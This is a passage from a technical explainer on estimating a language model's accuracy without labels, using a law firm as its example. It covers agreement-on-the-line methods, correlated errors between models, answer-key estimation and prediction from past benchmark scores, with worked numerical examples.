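With labels from several practice areas, the firm could instead fit a line that relates average confidence to accuracy. This allows the bias to change with difficulty, but it can magnify small changes in the model's stated confidence. Suppose the average confidence is 93% in contracts, where lawyers found 85% of the answers correct, and 91% in litigation, where they found 50% correct. If the firm fit a line to these two areas, a new prompt wording that raised the average confidence by one point would raise the estimated accuracy by 17.5 points.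 If the average confidence had been 90% in contracts and 60% in litigation, the same change would raise the estimate by only about 1.2 points.

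## Fine-tuning experiments: agreement-on-the-line in language models

Most of the estimators so far work with one model at a time. Agreement-on-the-line uses a group of models that do the same task. It needs labels for the original dataset but not for a second, shifted dataset. For example, the firm might have labeled questions about contracts from 2020 and unlabeled ones about this year's contracts.

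### Two lines for image classifiers

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and compared each one's accuracy on original and shifted data. For many shifts, a plot of one accuracy against the other was almost a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997). Changing the model type, the amount of training data or the training time moved models along the line but not off it.

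The line fits best after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b.

Finding a and b this way requires labels for the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on each dataset, which needs no labels. When the accuracies followed a line, the agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept:

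Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(original agreement) + b.

| Shift | Accuracy line (a, b) | Agreement line (a, b) | R² (accuracy, agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to newly collected photographs | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 |
| Satellite images to later years | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 |
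| Tumor images to a new hospital | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 |

Small differences between the lines matter. For a model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the accuracy line predicts 76% on CIFAR-10.2 and the agreement line predicts 80%. Neither line fits the tumor images. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% on the new one. A user would have seen this problem from the agreement line's poor fit, without any labels.

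Nobody has fully explained why the lines match. It can't be simply because agreement equals accuracy, since the two rates usually differ in these experiments. Calibration doesn't seem to be necessary. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement ranked image models well on two shifted datasets where calibration had broken down, and better on the one with the worse calibration. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simplified model that the slopes match under certain conditions but the intercepts can differ. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, random forests and other older methods followed the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement lines generally had a different slope or intercept.

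### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues turned the pattern into two estimators. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on the labeled original data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the original and the shifted data.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreement rates and fit a line to get a and b.
4. Put each model's original accuracy into the equation for accuracy, and convert the result back into a share.

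Suppose one pair of models agrees on 85% of the original questions and 70% of the shifted ones, and a second pair agrees on 75% and 58%. The transformed values are 1.036 and 0.524 for the first pair, and 0.674 and 0.202 for the second. The line through these two points has a slope of (0.524 − 0.202)/(1.036 − 0.674), or about 0.89, and an intercept of about −0.40. A model with an original accuracy of 80% has a transformed value of 0.84. Its predicted transformed value on the shifted questions is 0.89 × 0.84 − 0.40 = 0.35, or an accuracy of about 64%.

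A line through the untransformed percentages would also give 64% here. But for a model with an original accuracy of 20%, it would predict −8%, while the line through the transformed percentages predicts 13%.

ALine-S uses a model's own agreement with the others only to help fit the line. ALine-D uses it directly. Let Oᵢ be model i's accuracy on the original data and Sᵢ its unknown accuracy on the shifted data. For each pair of models, the two line equations combine into

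½[Φ⁻¹(Sᵢ) + Φ⁻¹(Sⱼ)] = Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) + a × {½[Φ⁻¹(Oᵢ) + Φ⁻¹(Oⱼ)] − Φ⁻¹(original agreement)}.

The part in braces is the gap between accuracy and agreement on the original data, which can be measured because that data is labeled. The method assumes that the shift multiplies this gap by a. The estimate can therefore still be accurate when two models agree more often than they are right.

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on the original questions and agree on 85% of them, but agree on only 66% of the shifted questions, where the line predicts 70%. With the same slope, the right-hand side is 0.41 + 0.89 × (0.84 − 1.04), or about 0.24. If the models are equally accurate on the shifted questions, their estimated accuracy is 59% each, 5 points below the ALine-S estimate.

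One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, so ALine-D needs at least three models. If the right-hand sides for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, the only solution is 0.45 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C, which correspond to accuracies of 67%, 60% and 52%. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, so ALine-D finds the least-squares fit.

On the eight image shifts where the lines fit well, ALine-D had an average MAE of 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for ATC. On the tumor images, the error was 5.5 points for ALine-D and 11.9 for ATC. Saved copies from different stages of a single training run could replace a large collection of models, with errors of 2.2 points on one shift and 3.6 on another.

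Baek and colleagues also ran one test on language. They took 99 models trained on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and predicted their F1 scores on questions about Amazon reviews. To measure agreement between two models, they scored one's answers using the other's as the answer key. ALine-D's error was 2.8 points.

### Copies that agree too much

To apply the method to a language model, the firm would need several versions of the model. The cheapest way to get them is to fine-tune separate copies of one pretrained model, which means training each copy further on a particular task. But light fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so the copies may make the same mistakes.

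Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured how similar such copies can be. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of several language tasks, changing only the random seed. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the copies were right 85.1% of the time but agreed with each other 94.8% of the time. Two copies were both right on 82.4% of the questions, so they were both wrong on 12.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 2%.

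ALine-D corrects for errors that the copies share on the original data, but it can overestimate accuracy if the copies keep agreeing on the shifted data while their accuracy falls. Suppose the pairs in the earlier example agreed on 82% and 71% of the shifted questions instead of 70% and 58%. The fitted line would have a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of −0.12, and the model with 80% accuracy on the original data would have a predicted accuracy of 76% on the shifted data. If its true accuracy there were still 64%, the estimate would be 12 points too high.

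### What to randomize

Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested whether the copies can differ enough. Their main language experiments used 450 fine-tuned runs of two small models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. Each model received a new output layer, which turns its internal state into an answer. Within a group of copies, they varied one of three things:

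- the random starting values of the output layer
- the order of the training data
- the subset of the training data, with each copy seeing a different random 10%

They also varied the length of training, so that the copies would differ in accuracy and the points would spread out along a line.

The question-answering models were trained on SQuAD and tested on SQuAD-Shifts, which has similar questions about other texts. The classifiers were trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their shifted test data came from SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. Only random output layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the agreement line was closer to the diagonal, as in the example of copies that agree too much.

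The table shows ALine-D's errors as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% on a true score of 60% is 6 points. It includes results for BERT, an older language model.

| Model and shifted test | Random output layer | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium, Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT2-Medium, Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| OPT-125M, Amazon reviews | 6.5 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
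| OPT-125M, Reddit posts | 5.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| BERT, Amazon reviews | 14.7 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| BERT, Reddit posts | 8.6 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| OPT-125M, SNLI | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

Random output layers gave the smallest error in every row, though for BERT the advantage over data order was small. These two groups used the same base model, task and training procedure, and both trained on all the data, so the choice of what to randomize must have caused the difference between them. But the copies in the subset group trained on only a tenth of the data, which may account for part of their larger error.

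The design doesn't show why the output layer matters. One possibility is that copies with different starting layers make different arbitrary guesses on unfamiliar inputs, and light training doesn't remove those differences. Another is that any source of randomness would work if the copies moved far enough apart. Two results fit the second explanation. When Saxena and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch for up to 200 passes over the data, all three kinds of randomness made the lines match. The choice of randomness also mattered less when they fine-tuned whole models than when they froze CLIP, a model that links images and text, and trained only an output layer on top. On corrupted images, the errors with frozen CLIP were 15% with random output layers and 36% to 37% with the other two kinds of randomness.

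Frozen language models followed this pattern less clearly. On SNLI, random output layers gave the lowest error for OPT-125M, at 5.4% compared with 8.6% for data subsets and 12.4% for data order. For GPT2-Medium, data subsets were slightly better than random output layers, at 5.3% compared with 5.9%, so the study's own results include exceptions to its rule that only random output layers work.

### Mixing different base models

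Another way to get varied models is to start from different base models. This could fail if each kind of pretraining put its models on a separate accuracy line, as happens with some image models. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven base models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, with up to 7 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models all followed the same accuracy line, and the agreement line nearly matched it.

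They then compared ALine with other estimators on this mixed group. These errors are again percentages of the true score.

| Shifted test | ALine-D | ALine-S | Agreement alone | ATC | Average confidence | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 3.6 | 4.9 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 34.9 | 7.3 |
| Reddit posts | 3.6 | 3.5 | 26.6 | 19.1 | 30.9 | 9.2 |
| *New York Times* articles | 1.6 | 1.8 | 23.5 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 2.8 |
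| New Wikipedia articles | 6.3 | 6.6 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 26.0 | 7.5 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| SNLI | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 8.4 |

One of the two ALine methods had the smallest error on every test except the new Wikipedia articles. According to the paper, the next best confidence method had up to 20% more error on question answering. That is true of ATC, but the error of the difference of confidences was never more than about 6 percentage points above ALine-D's. The comparison is also uneven, because the confidence methods can't predict F1 and predicted exact matches instead.

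Some of these tests were easy. Saxena and colleagues note that performance hardly dropped on the *New York Times* articles, the new Wikipedia articles and the other kinds of MNLI text. The firm could do well there by assuming that accuracy hasn't changed, but the table doesn't include that baseline. Amazon and Reddit are harder, and ALine clearly does better than the other methods on them.

If a model's true accuracy on SNLI is 70%, an error of 2.9% is 2 percentage points, which is as good as an estimate from about 324 labels. The 11.7% error from using only copies of OPT-125M would be 8 points, as good as an estimate from about 20 labels. The mixed group included much larger models, which may explain part of this difference. ALine also needs labels for the original data, which the firm would have to pay for if it didn't already have them.

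The shared accuracy line may depend on which models are included. Saxena and colleagues suspect that their base models had similar pretraining text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied a related question by comparing the losses of over 6,000 saved copies of language models, none fine-tuned for a task, on different datasets. Loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct text. Changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the relation between losses on different datasets, while switching between very different architectures barely affected it. A firm that combines open models from several developers therefore can't assume that they share a line.

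### Models that write their answers

In the SQuAD experiments above, the models predicted where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Saxena and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2 to write the answer itself, which is closer to how people use language models now. Because this version has no new output layer to randomize, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and randomized the starting values of those weights.

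All three kinds of randomness now made the lines match. ALine-S had errors of 1.3 to 3.5 points on the four SQuAD-Shifts tests, and no kind of randomness was best on all of them. Saxena and colleagues suggest that choosing from the whole vocabulary at each step makes the copies differ enough. But they also used a much higher learning rate than for the models that pointed to phrases, so the cause could be the training rather than the format.

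The generative models were also weak. Their F1 scores seem to have been typically only about 20% to 30%, judging from a comparison of the prediction errors in points with the same errors as percentages of the true score. The accuracy and agreement lines also matched for a mixed group of GPT and OPT models, including on a set of translated questions. All of these answers were short phrases, and Saxena and colleagues leave long answers to future work.

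### When the lines mislead

Users should not trust ALine's estimate if the agreement rates don't follow a line, which they can check without new labels. In their main comparison, Saxena and colleagues left out the twelve shifts where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, all of which involved images. On those shifts, ALine-D's errors were 10% to 74% of the true score, and ATC did better on eleven of the twelve.

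The cutoff is hard to choose. On one set of blurred images, the agreement line had an R² of 0.93, which looks like a good fit, but ALine-D's error was 66%. In Baek and colleagues' test on Amazon reviews, the R² was 0.94 and the error only 2.8 points. The cutoff would have rejected both. There is also little evidence of how well it detects failures in language models, since it removed no language test.

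A good fit isn't enough either. With the frozen CLIP model, copies that differed only in data order also had agreement rates that closely followed a line, so they would have passed the check, but the line's slope was wrong. The firm would also need to know how the copies were made.

The accuracies themselves may not follow a line. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, and all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies differed only in the starting values of their output layers and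 the order of their training data, so random output layers did not prevent this spread in accuracy.

ALine-S would give these 100 copies almost identical estimates, because their original accuracies were almost identical. ALine-D could separate them only by their agreement, but two copies that get every yes/no question wrong agree just as often as two that get every one right.

This can happen whenever models rely on the same misleading cue. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) explains that such cues make errors dependent and raise agreement. If every copy had learned from the firm's old matters that long contracts are usually enforceable, the copies would keep agreeing about long contracts after that stopped being true. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can cause another problem, in which models with higher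 accuracy on the original data do worse on the shifted data.

The relationship can also be nonlinear. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Fine-tuned models mostly followed a common line, but on DROP, which often requires arithmetic, scores rose much faster once models passed an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD. A line fitted to weaker models would therefore have underestimated the best models' DROP scores.

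### Larger models

There appears to be no published test of agreement-on-the-line on language models with more than 7 billion parameters, or on current reasoning models. The closest recent evidence concerns accuracy alone. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, then tested them on seven other datasets that ask about the relation between two sentences. These are the accuracies of the largest models after training on SNLI:

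| Model | SNLI (original) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2-32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

OLMo2 scored 16 points lower than the other model on SciTail and 20 points higher on PAWS. If both models followed one rising line, OLMo2 would score slightly higher on every shifted test. Mixing these two families to predict accuracy on either test would therefore be risky.

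Boglioni and colleagues also followed single training runs, controlling for accuracy on the original data. In some models, doing better than expected on one shifted test went with doing better on another, while in others it went with doing worse, and there was no clear trend with model size. The results don't rule out agreement-on-the-line in large models, because the researchers did not measure agreement and used few training examples. They also kept the models' original output layers, so their copies lacked the randomness that worked best in the smaller models.

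The bigger obstacle for the firm is that it plans to prompt its model, not fine-tune it. Awadalla and colleagues found that prompted models usually scored higher on the shifted data than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. A line fitted to fine-tuned copies would therefore tend to underestimate the firm's model. Fitting the line to prompted models may not work either, since agreement-on-the-line failed for saved copies of OLMo-7B that had no fine-tuning.

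## Comparisons of prompted models: shared errors and agreement

The firm can send its 1,000 questions to models from several providers and count how often the answers match, without fine-tuning anything. There appears to be only one direct test of agreement-on-the-line for language models used this way, and the result was negative.

In an appendix to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues tested copies of one language model, OLMo-7B, saved at different points in its pretraining. They used no fine-tuning or worked examples. Neither F1 scores nor agreement rates showed a close linear relationship between the original and shifted data, so the usual check of the agreement line's fit would have caught the problem. The appendix also reports a "few-shot" experiment in which the performance and agreement lines matched, but it involved training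 output layers for the image model CLIP on ten pictures per class, so the result does not apply to prompts with worked examples.

One unfinished base model differs a lot from a set of commercial chat models. The best evidence about the chat models is indirect and comes from studies of how often models make the same mistakes.

### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the published answers from two leaderboards to measure, for each pair of models, how often the two chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

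| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong option, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. According to the regression for HELM, two models from different companies would choose the same wrong option 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if both were one standard deviation less accurate. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

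Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their measure compares the observed agreement a with the agreement e expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e).

The similarity measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. The paper calculates *a* from the models' probabilities for each option, but the measure also works with the chosen options alone. The paper divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, especially among instruction-tuned models.

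Models' errors also overlap on questions without answer options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

Adding more models helps less than these pairwise figures suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2% predicted from the pairwise correlations. On graduate-level science questions asked without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7%. When every model is wrong, comparing their answers can signal an error only if the wrong answers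 differ.

### What shared errors do to an estimate

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. The firm doesn't know this, so it infers their accuracy from how often they agree, using the earlier formula, which assumes independent errors. But the models may fail on the same questions, and when they do, they may pick the same wrong option.

| Both models wrong | Same option when both wrong | Agreement | Inferred accuracy |
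|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent) | 33% (random) | 52% | 70% |
| 9% | 60% | 54% | 72% |
| 18% | 33% | 64% | 79% |
| 18% | 60% | 69% | 82% |

The 60% is the HELM average for how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. If both models are wrong on 18% of questions, their errors have a correlation of 0.43, which is close to the averages of 0.38 and 0.46 that Chen measured in a pool of 15 current models. With these values, the accuracy estimate is 12 percentage points too high. Most of the excess comes from the models failing on the same questions, which the 60% figure doesn't measure because it covers only questions that both models get wrong.

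The raw agreement rate of 69% happens to be close to the true accuracy. Agreement exceeds a model's accuracy by

(share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only that model is right).

Here the two shares are 10.8% and 12%, so they nearly cancel. They don't cancel when one model is much better than the other. Suppose a strong model is right on 85% of questions and a weak one on 60%. Both are right on 57% and give the same wrong answer on 7%, so they agree on 64%. If the firm uses the strong model's answers as the answer key, it overestimates the weak model's accuracy by 4 points. If it uses the weak model's answers instead, it underestimates the strong model's accuracy by 21 points.

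Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade the others on HELM. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, and understated that of stronger ones. Asking a model to judge free-form answers without an answer key has a similar effect. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

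### Estimating an answer key from the answers

Instead of trusting one model as the key, the firm can estimate the key and the models' accuracies together. The standard method dates from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how it applies to language models. Each model has a table, called a confusion matrix, of the probabilities that it gives answer j when the correct answer is i. The calculation can start from majority votes:

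1. Treat the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each model's confusion matrix from the provisional key.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can favor the minority answer. Suppose one model with an estimated accuracy of 90% answers "yes" to a question, and two models with estimated accuracies of 65% each answer "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of "yes" are (0.9/0.1) × (0.35/0.65)², or about 2.6 to 1.

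The method assumes that the models err independently given the correct answer, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) relaxes this assumption by treating each item as easy or hard, with a different confusion matrix for each case, which can account for models failing on the same items. It still warns that, without reference labels, this approach recovers at best the consensus of the models reading the items. When the models are very similar, the added complexity may change nothing. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a related method applied to frontier models that judged debate responses produced exactly the same rankings as their average scores.

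### Ranking models in groups of three

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) aims only to rank models. It compares three models at a time. Each model serves as judge of the other two, and the one whose answers are closer to the judge's wins. The model that loses both of its comparisons is ranked worst of the three. Repeating this over many triplets gives a full ranking.

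They prove that the worst model is always identified if

a₃ < a₁ + a₂ − 1 − m,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the accuracies from best to worst, and m is the largest share of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer. The two better models must both be right on at least a₁ + a₂ − 1 of the questions, while the worst can agree with either on at most a₃ + m. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 50%, the guarantee holds as long as m is below 20%. With 80%, 70% and 60%, there is no guarantee even if m is zero, though the method may still work.

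The triplet method was tested on news summaries from 40 models, with word overlap as the measure of closeness. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true ranking, the version that uses all triplets scored 0.89 and 0.88 on two datasets. A method that compares each summary with the most common word pairs across all models scored 0.81 and 0.79. The true ranking was also based on word overlap, in this case with a reference summary, so the experiment doesn't show that the triplet method can detect a fluent summary that contains a false statement.

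Dhurandhar and colleagues simulated their multiple-choice data. All the methods did very poorly when there were few possible answers, because weak models often matched by chance and their matches counted as votes for each other. The researchers expect m to be small for long answers, which can be wrong in many ways. This may not help much with legal memos, since many of them end in a yes or a no.

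### When the best model is ranked last

Suppose model A answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly, and models B and C answer 70% correctly each. If A's errors are independent of the others', A agrees with each of them on 66% of questions. If B and C's errors are also independent of each other, B and C agree on 58%, and both methods rank A first.

Now suppose B and C are wrong together on 18% of questions instead of 9%. They then agree with each other on 76% of questions, more than either agrees with A, so both vote against A in the triplet. The earlier equations for three models give accuracy estimates of 72% for A and 86% for B and C. A falls to last place once B and C are wrong together on more than 13% of questions, an error correlation of only 0.19.

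The order can also stay correct when the models' errors overlap heavily. If A's few errors all fall on questions that B and C also get wrong, its agreement with each of them rises to 80%, and its estimated accuracy is 92% while theirs stays at 86%. The best model therefore keeps its top rank when it fails only where the others also fail, but it may lose that rank when the weaker models share errors that it avoids. They would share such errors on questions about a recently overturned rule, for example, if only the newest model had learned of the change.

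A faulty prompt can also produce a misleading majority. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) asked 34 models to reply with only the number of an option. Six models had almost identical scores, between 22% and 27%, on all six benchmarks. They probably chose the same option number every time, which would mean they agreed on nearly every question but were right only about a quarter of the time. The firm should remove such models before comparing the rest.

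### Do prompted models follow one line?

If prompted models' accuracies on original and altered questions fell on one line, the firm might be able to find that line from how often the models agree. Recent studies mostly report whether models keep the same accuracy ranking, which is a weaker property.

Lunardi and colleagues rewrote each benchmark question five times. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the new wordings, but the order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so about 95% of model pairs stayed in the same order. In *Brittlebench*, the average rank correlation was 0.84 to 0.89 for most kinds of paraphrase in prompts without worked examples, but only 0.63 when the line breaks changed. *State of What Art?* (2024) found pairs of equally valid instructions that ranked models very differently. It used 100 questions per instruction and highlighted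 the most extreme pairs, so chance probably explains part of the difference in rankings.

A stable order of models doesn't imply that their scores fall on a line, because any rising curve preserves order. A line is also compatible with unequal losses. *VarBench* (2024) changed the values in grade-school mathematics problems, and one 7-billion-parameter model lost more than half of its score while others lost far less. On a probit line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, a model at 90% would fall to 78% and a model at 33% to about 17%, so we should expect large differences in relative loss.

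A single line clearly fails when the task changes, which is a harder test. Lunardi and colleagues report that, on the original questions, five models scored between 60% and 64% on ARC-C, a set of science questions, but between 31% and 67% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. None of these studies measured agreement between models, so it remains untested whether agreement would reveal a line for mild changes of wording.

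### Ranking tasks by difficulty

Agreement may still tell the firm which practice areas are hardest. Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rose only slightly on harder questions. If κ were the same in every area, agreement would fall along with accuracy. With κ = 0.35, about the value in the last row of the earlier table, and four options per question, the result would be:

| Practice area | True accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy inferred from independent errors |
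|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 90% | 88% | 94% |
| Tax | 70% | 69% | 82% |
| Litigation | 50% | 57% | 74% |

The inferred accuracies are in the right order but too high, and the overestimate is largest where the models are least accurate. If the models shared more errors in litigation, with a κ of 0.6, their agreement there would be 73%, and litigation would wrongly appear easier than tax.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) offers some support from real models. It used peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other models' answers. The scores were positively correlated with accuracy across subject areas, and larger Llama models received higher scores. But the test scored only three models, all from one family.

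Agreement rates are comparable only between tasks of the same format. Two models that guess at random agree on about half of yes/no questions but only about a quarter of four-option ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adds that raw agreement depends on how attractive the wrong options are.

The choice of models matters too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where models judged pairs of responses, the errors of frontier models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. The firm might therefore learn more by adding an open-weight model than a third frontier model, even if the open-weight model is less accurate.

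It can also check for shared errors directly. If all its models agree on 600 of the 1,000 questions, lawyers could grade a random 50 of those. Finding 10 wrong answers would suggest that the models share errors on about 120 questions, which looking for disagreements could not have revealed.

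## Statistical studies of past scores: predicting unseen benchmarks

Most language models come with a record of scores on public benchmarks. The law firm could try to predict its model's accuracy from that record, perhaps without running the model on its 1,000 questions at all. The methods for doing this differ in what they need from the target task:

| Needed from the target task | How the method makes its prediction |
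|---|---|
| Other models' scores on it | Fill in the missing cell in a table of models and tasks |
| Its questions, without labels | Rate what each question demands, or give more weight to similar old questions |
| A description of it | Ask a language model to forecast the score |

Predicting a missing entry in a score table requires other models' scores on the same benchmark, and producing those scores requires labels. If the firm had labels for its own questions, it could grade its model directly, so the method is mainly useful for benchmarks that belong to someone else. It could also help a firm that has graded several older models on its questions and wants to know how a new one would do before paying lawyers to grade it.

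### Filling in a table of scores

Suppose three models have scores in science, mathematics and law, and a fourth has no law score:

| Model | Science | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 90% | ? |

The simplest prediction for model D is the average law score of the other models, 25%. This ignores how strong D is. D beats the others' average by 20 points in science and 40 in mathematics, and adding the mean of these leads, 30 points, gives 55%. But law scores vary less between models than science and mathematics scores do, which a regression takes into account. Each extra point in science has gone with half a point in law, so D's 20-point lead in science adds 10 points to the average law score, giving a prediction of 35%.

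A low-rank method fits the same pattern to the whole table. It gives each model a number for its ability, and each task an average and a slope. With abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2 for the four models, every science score is 60 + 10 × ability, every mathematics score is 50 + 20 × ability, and every law score is 25 + 5 × ability. Model D has an ability of 2, so its predicted law score is again 35%. A rank-2 method adds a second number for each model and a second slope for each task, so it can represent a model that is better at coding than its general ability suggests.

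In 2023, Ye, Fu and colleagues used past scores to predict unseen ones on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Their predictor accounted for over 95% of the variation in scores they had hidden at random. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks to a few measures of capability, then fitted a separate predictor for each target task.

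Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, removed the need for a fixed set. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, has four steps:

1. Convert each percentage s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
2. Rescale each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
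3. Predict each missing score as (model's average) + (benchmark's average) − (overall average) + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark.
4. Convert the predictions back to percentages.

BenchPress predicted the hidden half of each model's known scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Regressions had similar errors but made no prediction for at least 14% of the hidden scores, because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks. BenchPress correctly ordered 84% of model pairs on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points.

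The median error of an accuracy estimate from a random sample is about 0.67 times the estimate's standard deviation, so at 70% accuracy about 45 labels would give the same median error. A random sample is still safer because the predictions include a few large misses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because those misses would dominate the average. Part of the prediction error comes from the scores themselves, since repeated runs of one benchmark can differ by 1 to 3 points and different testing software can shift a score by more than 5.

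Their test on newly released models is closer to how people would use the method. For each of 27 models, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, they counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 21 known scores and ten are revealed, ten of its 21 errors are zero, and the median is the smallest of the other 11. The error with one revealed score is therefore the most informative of the three.

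### Hidden cells and hidden columns

All of these tests leave other models' scores on the target benchmark in the table. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests a general-purpose method on four score tables, including the one for BenchPress, but it also holds out models rather than benchmarks. The firm's case is different because its questions are like a benchmark column with no scores.

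If the law column in the small table were empty, we could not calculate the average of 25 or the slope of 5. We would have to predict D's law score from its average on the other tasks, which is 85%. If D's true law score is 35%, that prediction is off by 50 points.

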